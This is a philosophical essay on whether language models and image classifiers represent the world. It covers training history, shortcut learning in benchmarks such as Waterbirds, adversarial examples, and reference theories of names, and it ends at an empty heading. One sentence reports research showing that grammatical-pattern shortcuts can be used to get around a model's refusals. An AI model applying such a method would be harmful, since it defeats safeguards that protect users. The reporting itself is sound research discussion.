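The second condition is harder to meet because predicting the next token is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this task the model's proximate function and ask whether the model could also have an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately, that it fulfils by predicting tokens.

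Their main argument is about human feedback. Developers collect questions, some with only one true answer, and have the model produce several answers to each. People rank these answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If true answers earn higher rewards, training keeps some internal states because they carry information about the world. When such a state leads to a false answer, it has failed at its function and so misrepresents the world.

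The model can be wrong quite often and still meet the condition, because the condition depends on function, not success rate. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim this only for domains where the feedback emphasised accuracy. If the raters graded medical answers but none about France, it is not obvious that the state behind "Berlin" gained any new function.

They argue more cautiously that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. Descriptions vastly outnumber the situations they describe, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Using probes, researchers found directions in its activations corresponding to whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours". When they flipped a piece in the activations from "yours"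 to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

The network therefore uses the state, but that does not show that the state is about a board. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that structural matches are easy to find. A system's internal states may match one structure only because that structure resembles another, and the match with the second may explain the system's success. In Othello, the list of moves fully determines the position on the board, so the network would have learned the same states from records generated by a program, even if no physical board had ever existed.

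The pre-training argument, that prediction can favour states that track whatever structure generated the text, also has an awkward consequence for corrupted data. In Krestnikov's coherent corpus, where "France" always became "Japan", facts about France still generated the sentences, so the states might well be about France under another name. But if someone had invented a consistent false geography and written a corpus from it, the invention would be the structure behind the text, and a state that tracked it would be doing what training selected it to do.

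### Truth or the raters' opinions

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from the same theory and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting the condition about selection history. On its account, the states of a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together, and finetuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs expressed in texts and annotations rather than towards the world.

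The claim about pre-training does not follow from the fact that the loss depends only on tokens. Natural selection depends only on survival and reproduction, but the frog's cells represent something that helped them contribute to reproduction, not reproduction itself. Similarly, a state in a language model might represent the location of Paris if tracking that location was how it lowered the loss.

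However, the world must have made that contribution. Where a corpus is accurate, tracking the world and tracking the words both help, and as with the frog, the history gives no reason to choose between them. Where the corpus is false, matching the text lowered the loss and matching the world raised it. So the ICML paper's claim is most convincing for the false sentences in corrupted data.

The same reasoning applies to feedback. Suppose raters grade answers to 1,000 questions and share a misconception about 50 of them. A model that always gives the true answer wins their approval 950 times, while one that always gives the answer the raters believe wins it 1,000 times. Training therefore favours the second model, at least if the 50 exceptions are not too hard to learn. If the raters are never wrong, the two models do equally well and training favours neither, as in the frog example.

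Other critics focus on the raters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. On this view, language models have only a second-hand connection to the world, through human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly observes that these models have access to truths only through the people who supply the data and feedback, and that people can easily distort those truths. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that such a model could have functions directed at particular things in the world.

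One reply is that these arguments would also apply to human learning. Parents correct a child who calls a fox a dog, and they rely on their own beliefs to do so. If feedback that passes through beliefs could only produce states about beliefs, the child's word "dog" would be about what parents think, which seems absurd. People learn a great deal about distant places and past events only from others. But the child also meets dogs, and a bite is feedback that doesn't pass through anyone's beliefs. In a later account of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models' complete dependence on other people's reports is a substantial difference from the biological case.

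A better reply is that training need not involve raters. When developers reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests, the reward depends on what the program does when it runs, not on anyone's opinion of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots, where training keeps some internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended. A robot that misjudges where a cup is will fail to pick it up, much as a frog that swallows a pellet goes hungry. The ICML argument does not fit these cases well, but the cases may do little to explain what fixes the content of a state about the capital of France.

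The ICML paper holds that a system can have abilities that matter in the world, at least in the case of understanding, without representing the world, so it does not conclude that models are incompetent. A model whose states tracked engineers' beliefs about bridges could give good advice on building them. It would also repeat any mistake the engineers shared, and the state behind the mistake would still accurately represent what the engineers believe.

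### A shortcut that always worked

In the earlier classifier example, all 1,000 cows stand on grass, and no other image contains grass. If the classifier relies on grass alone, its grass-sensitive state lowered the loss on every training example. Did that state acquire the function of detecting grass?

If content depends on causes, the cow classifier's internal state means "grass", because training kept that state for its response to green texture. The state is then accurate when the classifier is shown an empty meadow, as it is on the correlational theories, and the classifier errs only in inferring "cow" from "grass".

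If content instead depends on use, the state means something like "cow". The later layers use the state to produce the output "cow", which succeeded in training only when the label was "cow". Grass is like the black speck, and the label is like the food. On this view, the state's response to the empty meadow is an error, even though all its responses in training were correct.

This improves on the correlational theories, but the improvement does not extend to false labels. In the grass example every label was true, so "cow" and "something labelled 'cow'" applied to the same photographs. Only the second applies to the 50 mislabelled horses, and the loss on those photographs is lower when the network answers "cow". A use-based theory can therefore count the mistakes a shortcut causes as real errors while counting the network's "cow" responses to mislabelled horses as successes.

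### Designers, objectives and users

People who built a classifier to find cows would reject that verdict. They would say its function is to find cows because they made it for that purpose. On this view, the network makes an error every time it calls a mislabelled horse a cow. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, discusses similar proposals about scientific models and maps. If a user's intention settled what a map represents, using a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels could not count as misuse. Ruyant prefers to appeal to norms of appropriate use, which a model's makers or an established practice can set. He concludes that, on this approach, language models represent a class of "appropriate" texts that their makers have constructed, not the world directly.

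Intentions and norms explain why a whole product is faulty better than they explain what its parts represent. The designers intended the classifier to find cows, but they had no intentions about a pattern of activations they didn't know existed. A classifier can have the function of finding cows while one of its states has the function of detecting grass. Fodor's objection to relying on a teacher's intentions also applies to designers. Coelho Mollo and Millière want meaning that does not depend on human interpreters, so they look to the training history.

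They accept an unwelcome consequence of that choice. They imagine a language model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. It would produce the same answers as the trained model, but on their view it would represent nothing, because it would have no history that made some of its answers successes and others failures. The case adapts Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls the conclusion that Swampman's states have no content "arguably bad". On their view, researchers could never tell whether a network is in error by inspecting its weights alone, because they would also need to know how the network got those weights.

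Selection can also continue after gradient descent. Suppose a developer trains ten classifiers on the mislabelled photographs and keeps the one that does best on 500 photographs whose labels an expert has checked. That network survives partly because it was right about actual cows, even though the loss rewarded it for matching bad labels. Use after release can have a similar effect. A classifier that farmers keep because it counts their herds correctly may acquire the function of detecting cows. If surveyors keep the same classifier because it finds pasture, its response to an empty meadow counts as correct.

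These later pressures are weak, though. Choosing one network out of ten involves far less selection than the many thousands of training steps that shaped its weights. It also acts on the whole network, so it can explain why this classifier was chosen but not why it contains any particular state. A developer who wanted the cow state itself to have the function of detecting cows would do better to train the network further on the 500 checked photographs.

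## What a classifier represents when it learns a shortcut

The classifier that relied on grass was an invented example, but researchers have built and tested many networks like it. Their experiments can settle some questions whose answers had to be assumed in the thought experiments, such as whether a network that relies on the background has any information about the animal.

### Four senses of "spurious"

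Write y for the label and s for some feature of the input, such as grass. The correlation between them is spurious if s helps to predict the label in training,

P_train(y | s) ≠ P_train(y),

and either the relation differs where people use the system,

P_use(y | s) ≠ P_train(y | s),

or s does not matter to the task. There is no good formula for "does not matter". One might try saying that changing the feature would leave the right label unchanged, but that would make a cat's whiskers spurious too.

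In practice, researchers use several criteria to decide which correlations count as spurious. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 200 papers, 65 in depth, and found that researchers rarely discuss causes. Instead, they object that a correlation is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise to new data, is not one a person would use, or causes harm.

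*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that Zech and colleagues trained in 2018 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could make reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia.

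All four objections apply to this network, but in other circumstances only some of them would. If the developers had used it only in the original hospitals, and pneumonia rates there had stayed the same, the correlation would have generalised, but it would still have had nothing to do with the patients' lungs. Doctors also consider how common a disease is among their patients, so the reasoning would have been partly human-like. It could still have caused harm, since the network would have tended to miss sick patients at the hospitals where pneumonia was rare. Bell and Wang describe a similar conflict in software that screens job applicants, where a system that copies a recruiter's prejudices is both human-like and harmful.

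They conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user expects, not a property of the data. If so, calling a correlation spurious does not imply that anything in the network is false. The pneumonia network's information about hospitals, for example, was nearly always correct.

### Rules that pass the usual test

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Any correlation in the training data will also be in the test data, so the test cannot expose a rule that relies on it.

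"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted these pictures in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance once the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over location, although people expect shape to be what counts.

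### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset, Waterbirds, in which they controlled the correlation themselves. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a picture of water (an ocean or a lake) or of land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task was to say whether the bird was a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, they gave 95% of the birds of each kind the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the four groups:

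| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the training set, a water background raises the probability of a waterbird from 0.23 to 0.85. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues put half the birds of each kind on each background, so the background gives no information about which kind of bird is pictured.

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. It then classified all 4,795 training images correctly. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The average is high despite this failure because the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training set. Under the same weighting, a classifier that used only the background would average 95% while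 misclassifying every image whose background didn't match the bird.

A network stopped after one pass through the training data came close to that rule, with 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% in the worst group. Perhaps the network learns the background first and the exceptions later. It may have memorised some of the exceptions, but memorising training images would not explain 60% accuracy on new ones, so it must also have learned something about birds.

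Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. This raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% when combined with a strong penalty on large weights. The method requires someone to record the background of every training image.

### The same features with a new last layer

The last layer of an image classifier combines features from the earlier layers into a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced only its last layer. They trained the new layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, though their original network was already better than that of Sagawa and colleagues. Average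 accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, which makes sense because most of the weight in that average goes to images where the background is a good guide to the label.

So the earlier layers already contained enough information to classify the birds. A simpler experiment supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues showed networks the test birds on a plain grey background, without retraining anything:

| Share of training birds on the matching background | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
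|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row never saw a bird on the wrong background in training and did worse than chance on one of the mismatched groups, yet it classified birds on a grey background about as well as the other networks did.

These networks had all learned from other photographs before they saw Waterbirds, so their information about birds may have come from that earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple image in the top half (a handwritten 0 or 1) and a harder one in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks relied on the top half alone and got 0% accuracy on the worst mismatched group. A simple classifier could still identify the bottom image from their activations with high accuracy when that image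 showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks. A network can evidently fail to learn the intended feature if the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and is much easier to learn.

Information that a probe fails to find in the last layer's inputs may still exist elsewhere in the network. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that retraining on features from all the layers gave better worst-group accuracy.

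It is tempting to say that retraining lets the network report what it took the bird to be all along. But the balanced images also tell the new layer which feature to rely on. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that retraining helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set. They varied the balance of both sets and found that retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out images were better balanced. Where earlier methods had seemed to work without balanced data, they had mostly balanced it indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to images the network got wrong. The retrained network therefore relies on the bird because the researchers chose data in which only the bird predicts the label. (Some of those labels are themselves wrong, as Hill and colleagues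 mention in a footnote, so even a perfect bird classifier would not score 100%.)

### Encoding the bird, using the background, meaning "waterbird"

What information a network has, what information it relies on, and what its answer is about are separate questions. People often conflate them when they describe the Waterbirds result by saying that the network "thinks the background is the bird".

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires both encoding and use for representation, as do Harding's tests. The network encodes the bird if its activations carry enough information to tell which kind of bird the picture shows, and retraining the last layer shows that they do. It uses the background if changing the background changes its answers, and the gap in accuracy between the grey and the ordinary test images shows that it does. It also uses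 the bird, since it classifies most birds correctly when the background is grey and cannot help.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a picture are close to the sum of the scores it would give to the bird alone and to the background alone. Suppose positive totals mean "waterbird", water adds 1 and forest subtracts 1. A typical gull that adds 2 is classified as a waterbird even in a forest. A gull in an odd posture that adds only 0.5 is classified as a waterbird against a grey background but as a landbird in a forest. This would explain why the network gets some mismatched images right and others wrong.

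The training data may not settle whether the output means "waterbird". In the training set without mismatched images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. A developer who wanted to classify backgrounds could have used the same pictures, divided into the same two classes, and ended up with the same network. So neither the correlations in training nor the functions that training gave the output can make it mean "waterbird" rather than "water". In the group where this network classified 38.4% of the birds correctly, it would have been correct on 61.6% of the images if judged as a background classifier. If its output does mean "waterbird", that must be because of what the developers intended or how people later use it.

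With 5% of the birds on the wrong background, classifying by bird and classifying by background give different labels to 240 of the 4,795 training images. The network trained by Sagawa and colleagues learned to label all 240 by the bird. If an output's meaning depends on what training rewarded, this is a good reason to say that the output means "waterbird", and so that the network is wrong about the gull in the forest. The interpretation depends on only 5% of the images because both ways of classifying give the same labels to the rest.

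### What interventions can decide

Another candidate is that a state means "waterbird on water", a single content that includes both the bird and its surroundings. The candidates differ in when the state ought to be active:

| Picture | "waterbird" | "water" | "waterbird on water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | yes | yes | yes |
| waterbird on land | yes | no | no |
| landbird on water | no | yes | no |
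| landbird on land | no | no | no |

Swapping backgrounds tests this directly. If a state stays active when a gull is moved from the sea to a forest, "waterbird on water" is a poor description of what triggers it. If the state becomes inactive, it could mean "waterbird on water" and be correct, or it could mean "waterbird" and have failed to detect this one. This is the disjunction problem again, and more pictures of the same four kinds won't solve it. The new background may also affect the result. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that blanking out the top half of their two-part pictures does not make that half neutral, because a blank area looks more like a 1 than a 0.

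A researcher could instead ablate the background by finding the direction in the activations that separates water from land and removing it. If the network then classified the gull in the forest as a waterbird, and still classified gulls at sea as waterbirds, it must have had information about the bird that it could use separately from the background. If it had relied on a state that needed both bird and water, it would presumably now misclassify the gulls at sea. However, the direction may also carry information about birds, since bird type and background were correlated in training. Even a successful ablation would not show whether the background was part of what the output meant or only evidence for it.

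That distinction matters because people also use surroundings as evidence. A birdwatcher who sees a dim shape on a lake might call it a duck partly because it is on a lake. If the shape is a crow on a floating branch, the birdwatcher is wrong, because "duck" does not mean "duck or thing on a lake". The additive scores suggest that the network also treats the background as one piece of evidence among others. However, the birdwatcher can look more closely and withdraw the claim, whereas the classifier cannot check or revise its answer.

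Successfully retraining the last layer on balanced data is good evidence that the network encodes the bird separately enough for a simple classifier to pick it out. It is weaker evidence about what the original output meant, because the new layer has a different training history. If an output's meaning depends on that history, the case that it means "waterbird" is stronger after retraining than before, and we cannot infer the original meaning from the new one.

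Together, these results suggest that the features feeding the last layer represent "bird" and "water" separately, rather than as a single content, "bird-with-water". The results also show which evidence the network relies on for its output, but they don't settle what the output means, which depends on the theory of content.

### Vision and language models

Waterbirds is artificial and its networks are small. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had got wrong, and kept those where both the model and human reviewers attributed the error to a misleading feature. For example, an umbrella in a sunny scene could lead a model to answer that it is raining. For each remaining question, they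 generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, and kept the question only if at least one of three models' accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower with the feature present. This left 124 questions.

All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse than chance on the original pictures. The best got 37.9% correct, against 40.7% for guessing. These scores exaggerate the problem, because they had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test for models not used in the selection. OpenAI's o3 got 50.0% of these right, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions from the same sources.

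Prompts that warned models about misleading features helped, raising GPT-4o's score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. Further training helped more, raising the score of one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35.2% to 78.4% on misleading features that were not included in that further training. As with Waterbirds, the model could apparently do much of the task once training stopped favouring the shortcut. The training also had a similar drawback, as the model's overall performance fell by about 14 percentage points.

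Language models can also learn shortcuts from text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that they rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area, and that someone can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because the researchers could not confirm that those models had trained on the data containing the correlation. They did not test reasoning models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that spurious correlations also undermine methods for detecting a language model's false statements.

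Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact scores are out of date, but researchers are still studying the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) proposes another way to remove such correlations after training.

### Proxies for concepts

So far, every candidate for what a state means has been an ordinary concept, such as "bird" or "water". Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that neural networks have concepts at all. On this view, they have functional concept proxies instead. These internal structures give a network the abilities a concept would give a person, or better ones, but in some circumstances they fail in ways that show they are not concepts.

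Boge uses a fairly modest standard, on which a concept is a stable but revisable representation that its owner can combine with others and use when the thing it represents is absent. Alex, a parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, may meet this standard. He could say whether two objects, including ones he had never seen, were the same or different in colour or shape. This suggests that he represented colours and shapes separately and could apply either representation to a new object.

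The Waterbirds network does poorly by this standard. It has separate information about bird and background but can only add them up. A researcher can train a new last layer to classify by the bird alone, but then the researcher, not the network, has recombined the information. "Proxy" seems a good word for the feature the network relies on, which weakens the case for calling the network's answers false beliefs about birds.

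But people who have a concept also make mistakes by relying on context. A mistake shows that a classifier has learned a mere proxy only if it is a certain kind of mistake, and it is hard to say which kind without already knowing what having a concept requires. Boge also cites the lack of evidence that current networks are conscious, which will persuade only those who think that concepts require consciousness. The argument from recombination is less convincing for vision-language models. A model that can answer separate questions about umbrellas, sunlight and rain may well have separate concepts of them and still draw the wrong conclusion from an umbrella.

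Boge's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed through features that do not generalise. Boge worries more about the reverse case, an "Actually Smart Hans", in which a network succeeds through features that generalise well but that people have no concept for. His examples come from science and include AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

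### Patterns that people cannot see

There is evidence that image classifiers rely on such features. An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these alterations exploit non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label very well in ordinary images but that a tiny change can reverse.

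Their most telling experiment also used corrupted data. They altered an image of a dog, for example, until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". A training set made this way looks mislabelled to a person, but networks trained on it did well on unaltered images with ordinary labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the visible animal did not predict the new label. In the other, the researchers changed the labels by a fixed rule, so a network could have learned to call everything that looks like a dog a cat, but networks still learned the non-robust features.

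The labels that look false to us therefore did match something in the pictures. Freiesleben summarises a 2020 discussion in which the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that studying such predictive features could shed light on natural kinds, the categories that exist regardless of human purposes. If some non-robust features belong to natural kinds that people have not noticed, a network that relies on those features might be tracking those kinds.

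*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test. If non-robust features were as useful as the natural features of images, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The paper concludes that they are not real features in this sense. The test seems a reasonable one for a natural kind, because a pattern that only helps sort one collection of photographs into a fixed list of labels may be just another shortcut.

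Even if the patterns are real, whether the network is right about the altered dog depends on what its output means. If the output means "cat", it is false, because the picture shows a dog and the non-robust feature is misleading evidence, like the forest behind the gull. If it means that the pattern is present, it is true. The second reading is a serious option because the experiment shows that there is a definite pattern for the output to refer to. But the network's original training doesn't settle which reading is correct, because it rewarded "cat" when the animal and the pattern appeared together.

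Some adversarial examples may not involve any pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. In these cases, the network's output doesn't track any feature of the world, so it is natural to call it an error.

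## Whether names keep their reference when the data about them are false

An image classifier's labels are usually ordinary words. "Cat" had a meaning before anyone trained the network, and a labeller who applies it to a photograph of a dog is still using it with that meaning, which is why the label is wrong. Perhaps the network's output also has that meaning because of the word's history, whatever pattern in the pixels triggers it. Externalists about reference explain meaning by this kind of history. Their best-known arguments are about names, which makes them well suited to language models, since a corpus can contain many false statements about one person.

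### Reference by majority vote

On the description theory, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke describes a later version as a kind of vote, in which each property the speaker believes the named thing to have gets a weight. The name refers to the single object that has most of these properties by weight, or to nothing if there is no such object.

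If a name refers to whoever makes most of the beliefs a speaker would express with it true, nobody can be mostly wrong about its bearer. Suppose a student has ten equally weighted beliefs that he would express with the name "Peano". Seven fit Gödel and three fit Peano. The student's "Peano" then refers to Gödel, and the seven beliefs that looked false are true.

If we treat what a language model consistently says as its beliefs, the theory predicts that corrupted data will change what its names refer to. A corpus that coherently credits Peano with Gödel's life and work would make "Peano" refer to Gödel, so the model would have true beliefs about Gödel rather than false ones about Peano. A corpus with random errors, such as a different birthplace and profession for Peano in each document, would make the name refer to no one, so that model would have no false beliefs about Peano either.

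### Gödel and Schmidt

Kripke's best-known objection to the description theory is a story about Gödel. Many people know only one thing about Gödel, that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually wrote the proof and Gödel published it as his own. On the description theory, these people have been referring to Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke thinks they have plainly been referring to Gödel and believing something false about him.

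Kripke also gives real examples. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic now named after him, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. On the description theory, when these people say that Peano discovered the axioms, they are talking about Dedekind, and what they say is true.

On Kripke's alternative picture, someone first gives a person a name, as parents do, and others pass it on in a chain. A later speaker in the chain refers to the person who was given the name, even if he has forgotten where he heard it. For example, he can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if he can't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann.

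Defenders of the description theory can fall back on a description such as "the person these writers call 'Peano'". Kripke objects that if everybody relied on such a description, nobody's use of the name would refer to anyone. The description might still work for people who borrow the name from others who can already refer with it. But then the theory has the same consequence as Kripke's view when the data are corrupted, because false statements in the texts don't change whom their writers call "Peano".

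### Water, beeches and arthritis

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words that stand for kinds. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also discussed people who cannot tell elms from beeches. If one of them points at an elm and says "beech", he is wrong, because his word refers to whatever the experts count as a beech.

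Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to beliefs. In his example, a man with arthritis thinks it has spread to his thigh. He accepts his doctor's correction that arthritis affects only joints, so he had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and experiences, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. His belief there would have been true, and it would not have been about arthritis. So the community helps determine what he believes as well as what his words refer to.

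### What false text about Peano changes

If a model inherits reference from the people who wrote its training text, false statements about Peano don't change whom the name refers to. People who wrote that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete were still referring to Peano. When the model repeats the claim, it refers to him too, so its sentence is false, and any belief the sentence expresses is a false belief about him. This holds whether the errors are few or many, random or coherent, at least until the use of the name has shifted wholesale.

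The same reasoning applies to a model that says Berlin is the capital of France. It also gives a verdict on the 50 horses that a classifier learned to call cows. The labellers' word meant "cow", so the output is false of the horses. The state inside the network that produced the output may still have some other content. (Strictly, the network outputs a number, and its developers attach the word.)

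Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model, like the student Luke, may inherit reference from the history of the names in its training text, even if the model has no access to that history. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through a screen of text, which he learns to use competently. If Izzy writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, most people would take him to be talking about Peano.

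Izzy shows that isolation from the world does not rule out reference. He is weaker evidence that a model can refer, because he is a person who wants things (one of his messages is "Get me out of here!"). Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong to our speech community, but as a reason to think they do, they point out that models interact with us in apparently ordinary linguistic ways.

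They also consider whether a speaker must be able to draw some of the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". They expect models to do this well, since models are best at learning connections between words. However, heavy random corruption could destroy those connections. If Peano were a mathematician in one document, a river in the next and a brand of soap in a third, a model might fail to use the name for anything, which is a different failure from using it for the wrong person.

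### Borrowing a name without intending to

Kripke adds a condition that poses a problem for models. Someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot meet it either. They do not require a speaker to think consciously about reference. In their example, Lucy reads about Peano on an unreliable web page and forms a concept of him, which then explains how she uses his name. If she later called an aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept. They argue that a model has nothing comparable. Its developers break text into tokens for efficiency, without regard to meaning, and train it only to predict which tokens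 come next. They say the word "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the sports equipment.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes for the sake of argument that models have no intentions, and asks what the intention is needed for. People mostly use familiar names automatically. Once they have learned a name, they keep its reference as long as they don't intend to use it differently. When they first learn it, something must connect their use with earlier uses, and in people an intention does this. In a model, Koch argues, training does it instead, because developers build the model to use words as the texts use them. (A user can ask a model to call an aardvark Napoleon, but then it is the user who has changed the name's reference.)

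The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector the model starts with. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research finding that in BERT, an earlier language model, an ambiguous word's vectors cluster by sense once the model has taken the context into account. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* also points to features inside models that seem to correspond to particular entities. Such a feature might serve some of the functions of Lucy's concept. A description of token prediction also doesn't settle whether a model has intentions. The blogger anotherpanacea points out in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a description of neurons firing would leave out human intentions too.

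Koch's argument also has a gap, because a model could preserve how a word occurs in sentences without preserving what it refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, training on them would produce the same weights. An externalist can reply that this is another Twin Earth case, in which two identical models refer to different things because different people wrote their training texts. That seems right, but then training contributes only a causal link, and the two sides disagree about whether such a link is enough for reference.

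If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model's sentence about Peano is neither true nor false. It has only an "ersatz" meaning, which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend that readers choose the interpretation that would most improve their knowledge. On this view, a reader who knew that a corpus had swapped Peano and Gödel throughout should read the model's "Peano" as "Gödel", because that would give the reader more true beliefs.

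Another reply is that words have meaning in a language regardless of any one user's intentions. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, argues that human speech gets its meaning from both speakers' intentions and the language, while a model's output gets it only from the language. This explains how the output can be about Peano, but it must also explain why the model counts as using English when ants tracing words in the sand do not.

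### The designers' intentions

Perhaps the necessary intentions belong to the people who built the model. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Each gets messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Every message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The customers' forms and the bank's general intentions are enough for the name to refer.

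Wheeler thinks a language model needs a similar explanation because Koch's is mistaken. On this view, training uses texts only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. Wheeler partly relies on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. The objection may also prove too much, since a photocopier responds only to marks on paper, but the names on the copy still refer.

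On Wheeler's own view, a model's sentences can be true or false for the same reason a thermostat's display can. The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers designed it to show the temperature. Similarly, the makers of ChatGPT designed it to give true and relevant answers.

This is awkward when the data are false, because Wheeler also thinks that a model treats names roughly as the description theory says, using detailed descriptions to work out whom they refer to. If those descriptions determine reference, a corpus that swapped Peano and Gödel would change what the names refer to. If the designers' intention to follow ordinary usage takes priority, the names keep their reference and the model has malfunctioned, much as teleosemantics would say. Wheeler's emphasis on design suggests the second answer.

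Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object to relying on designers to explain why a model's text has meaning. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

### Libraries and newly coined names

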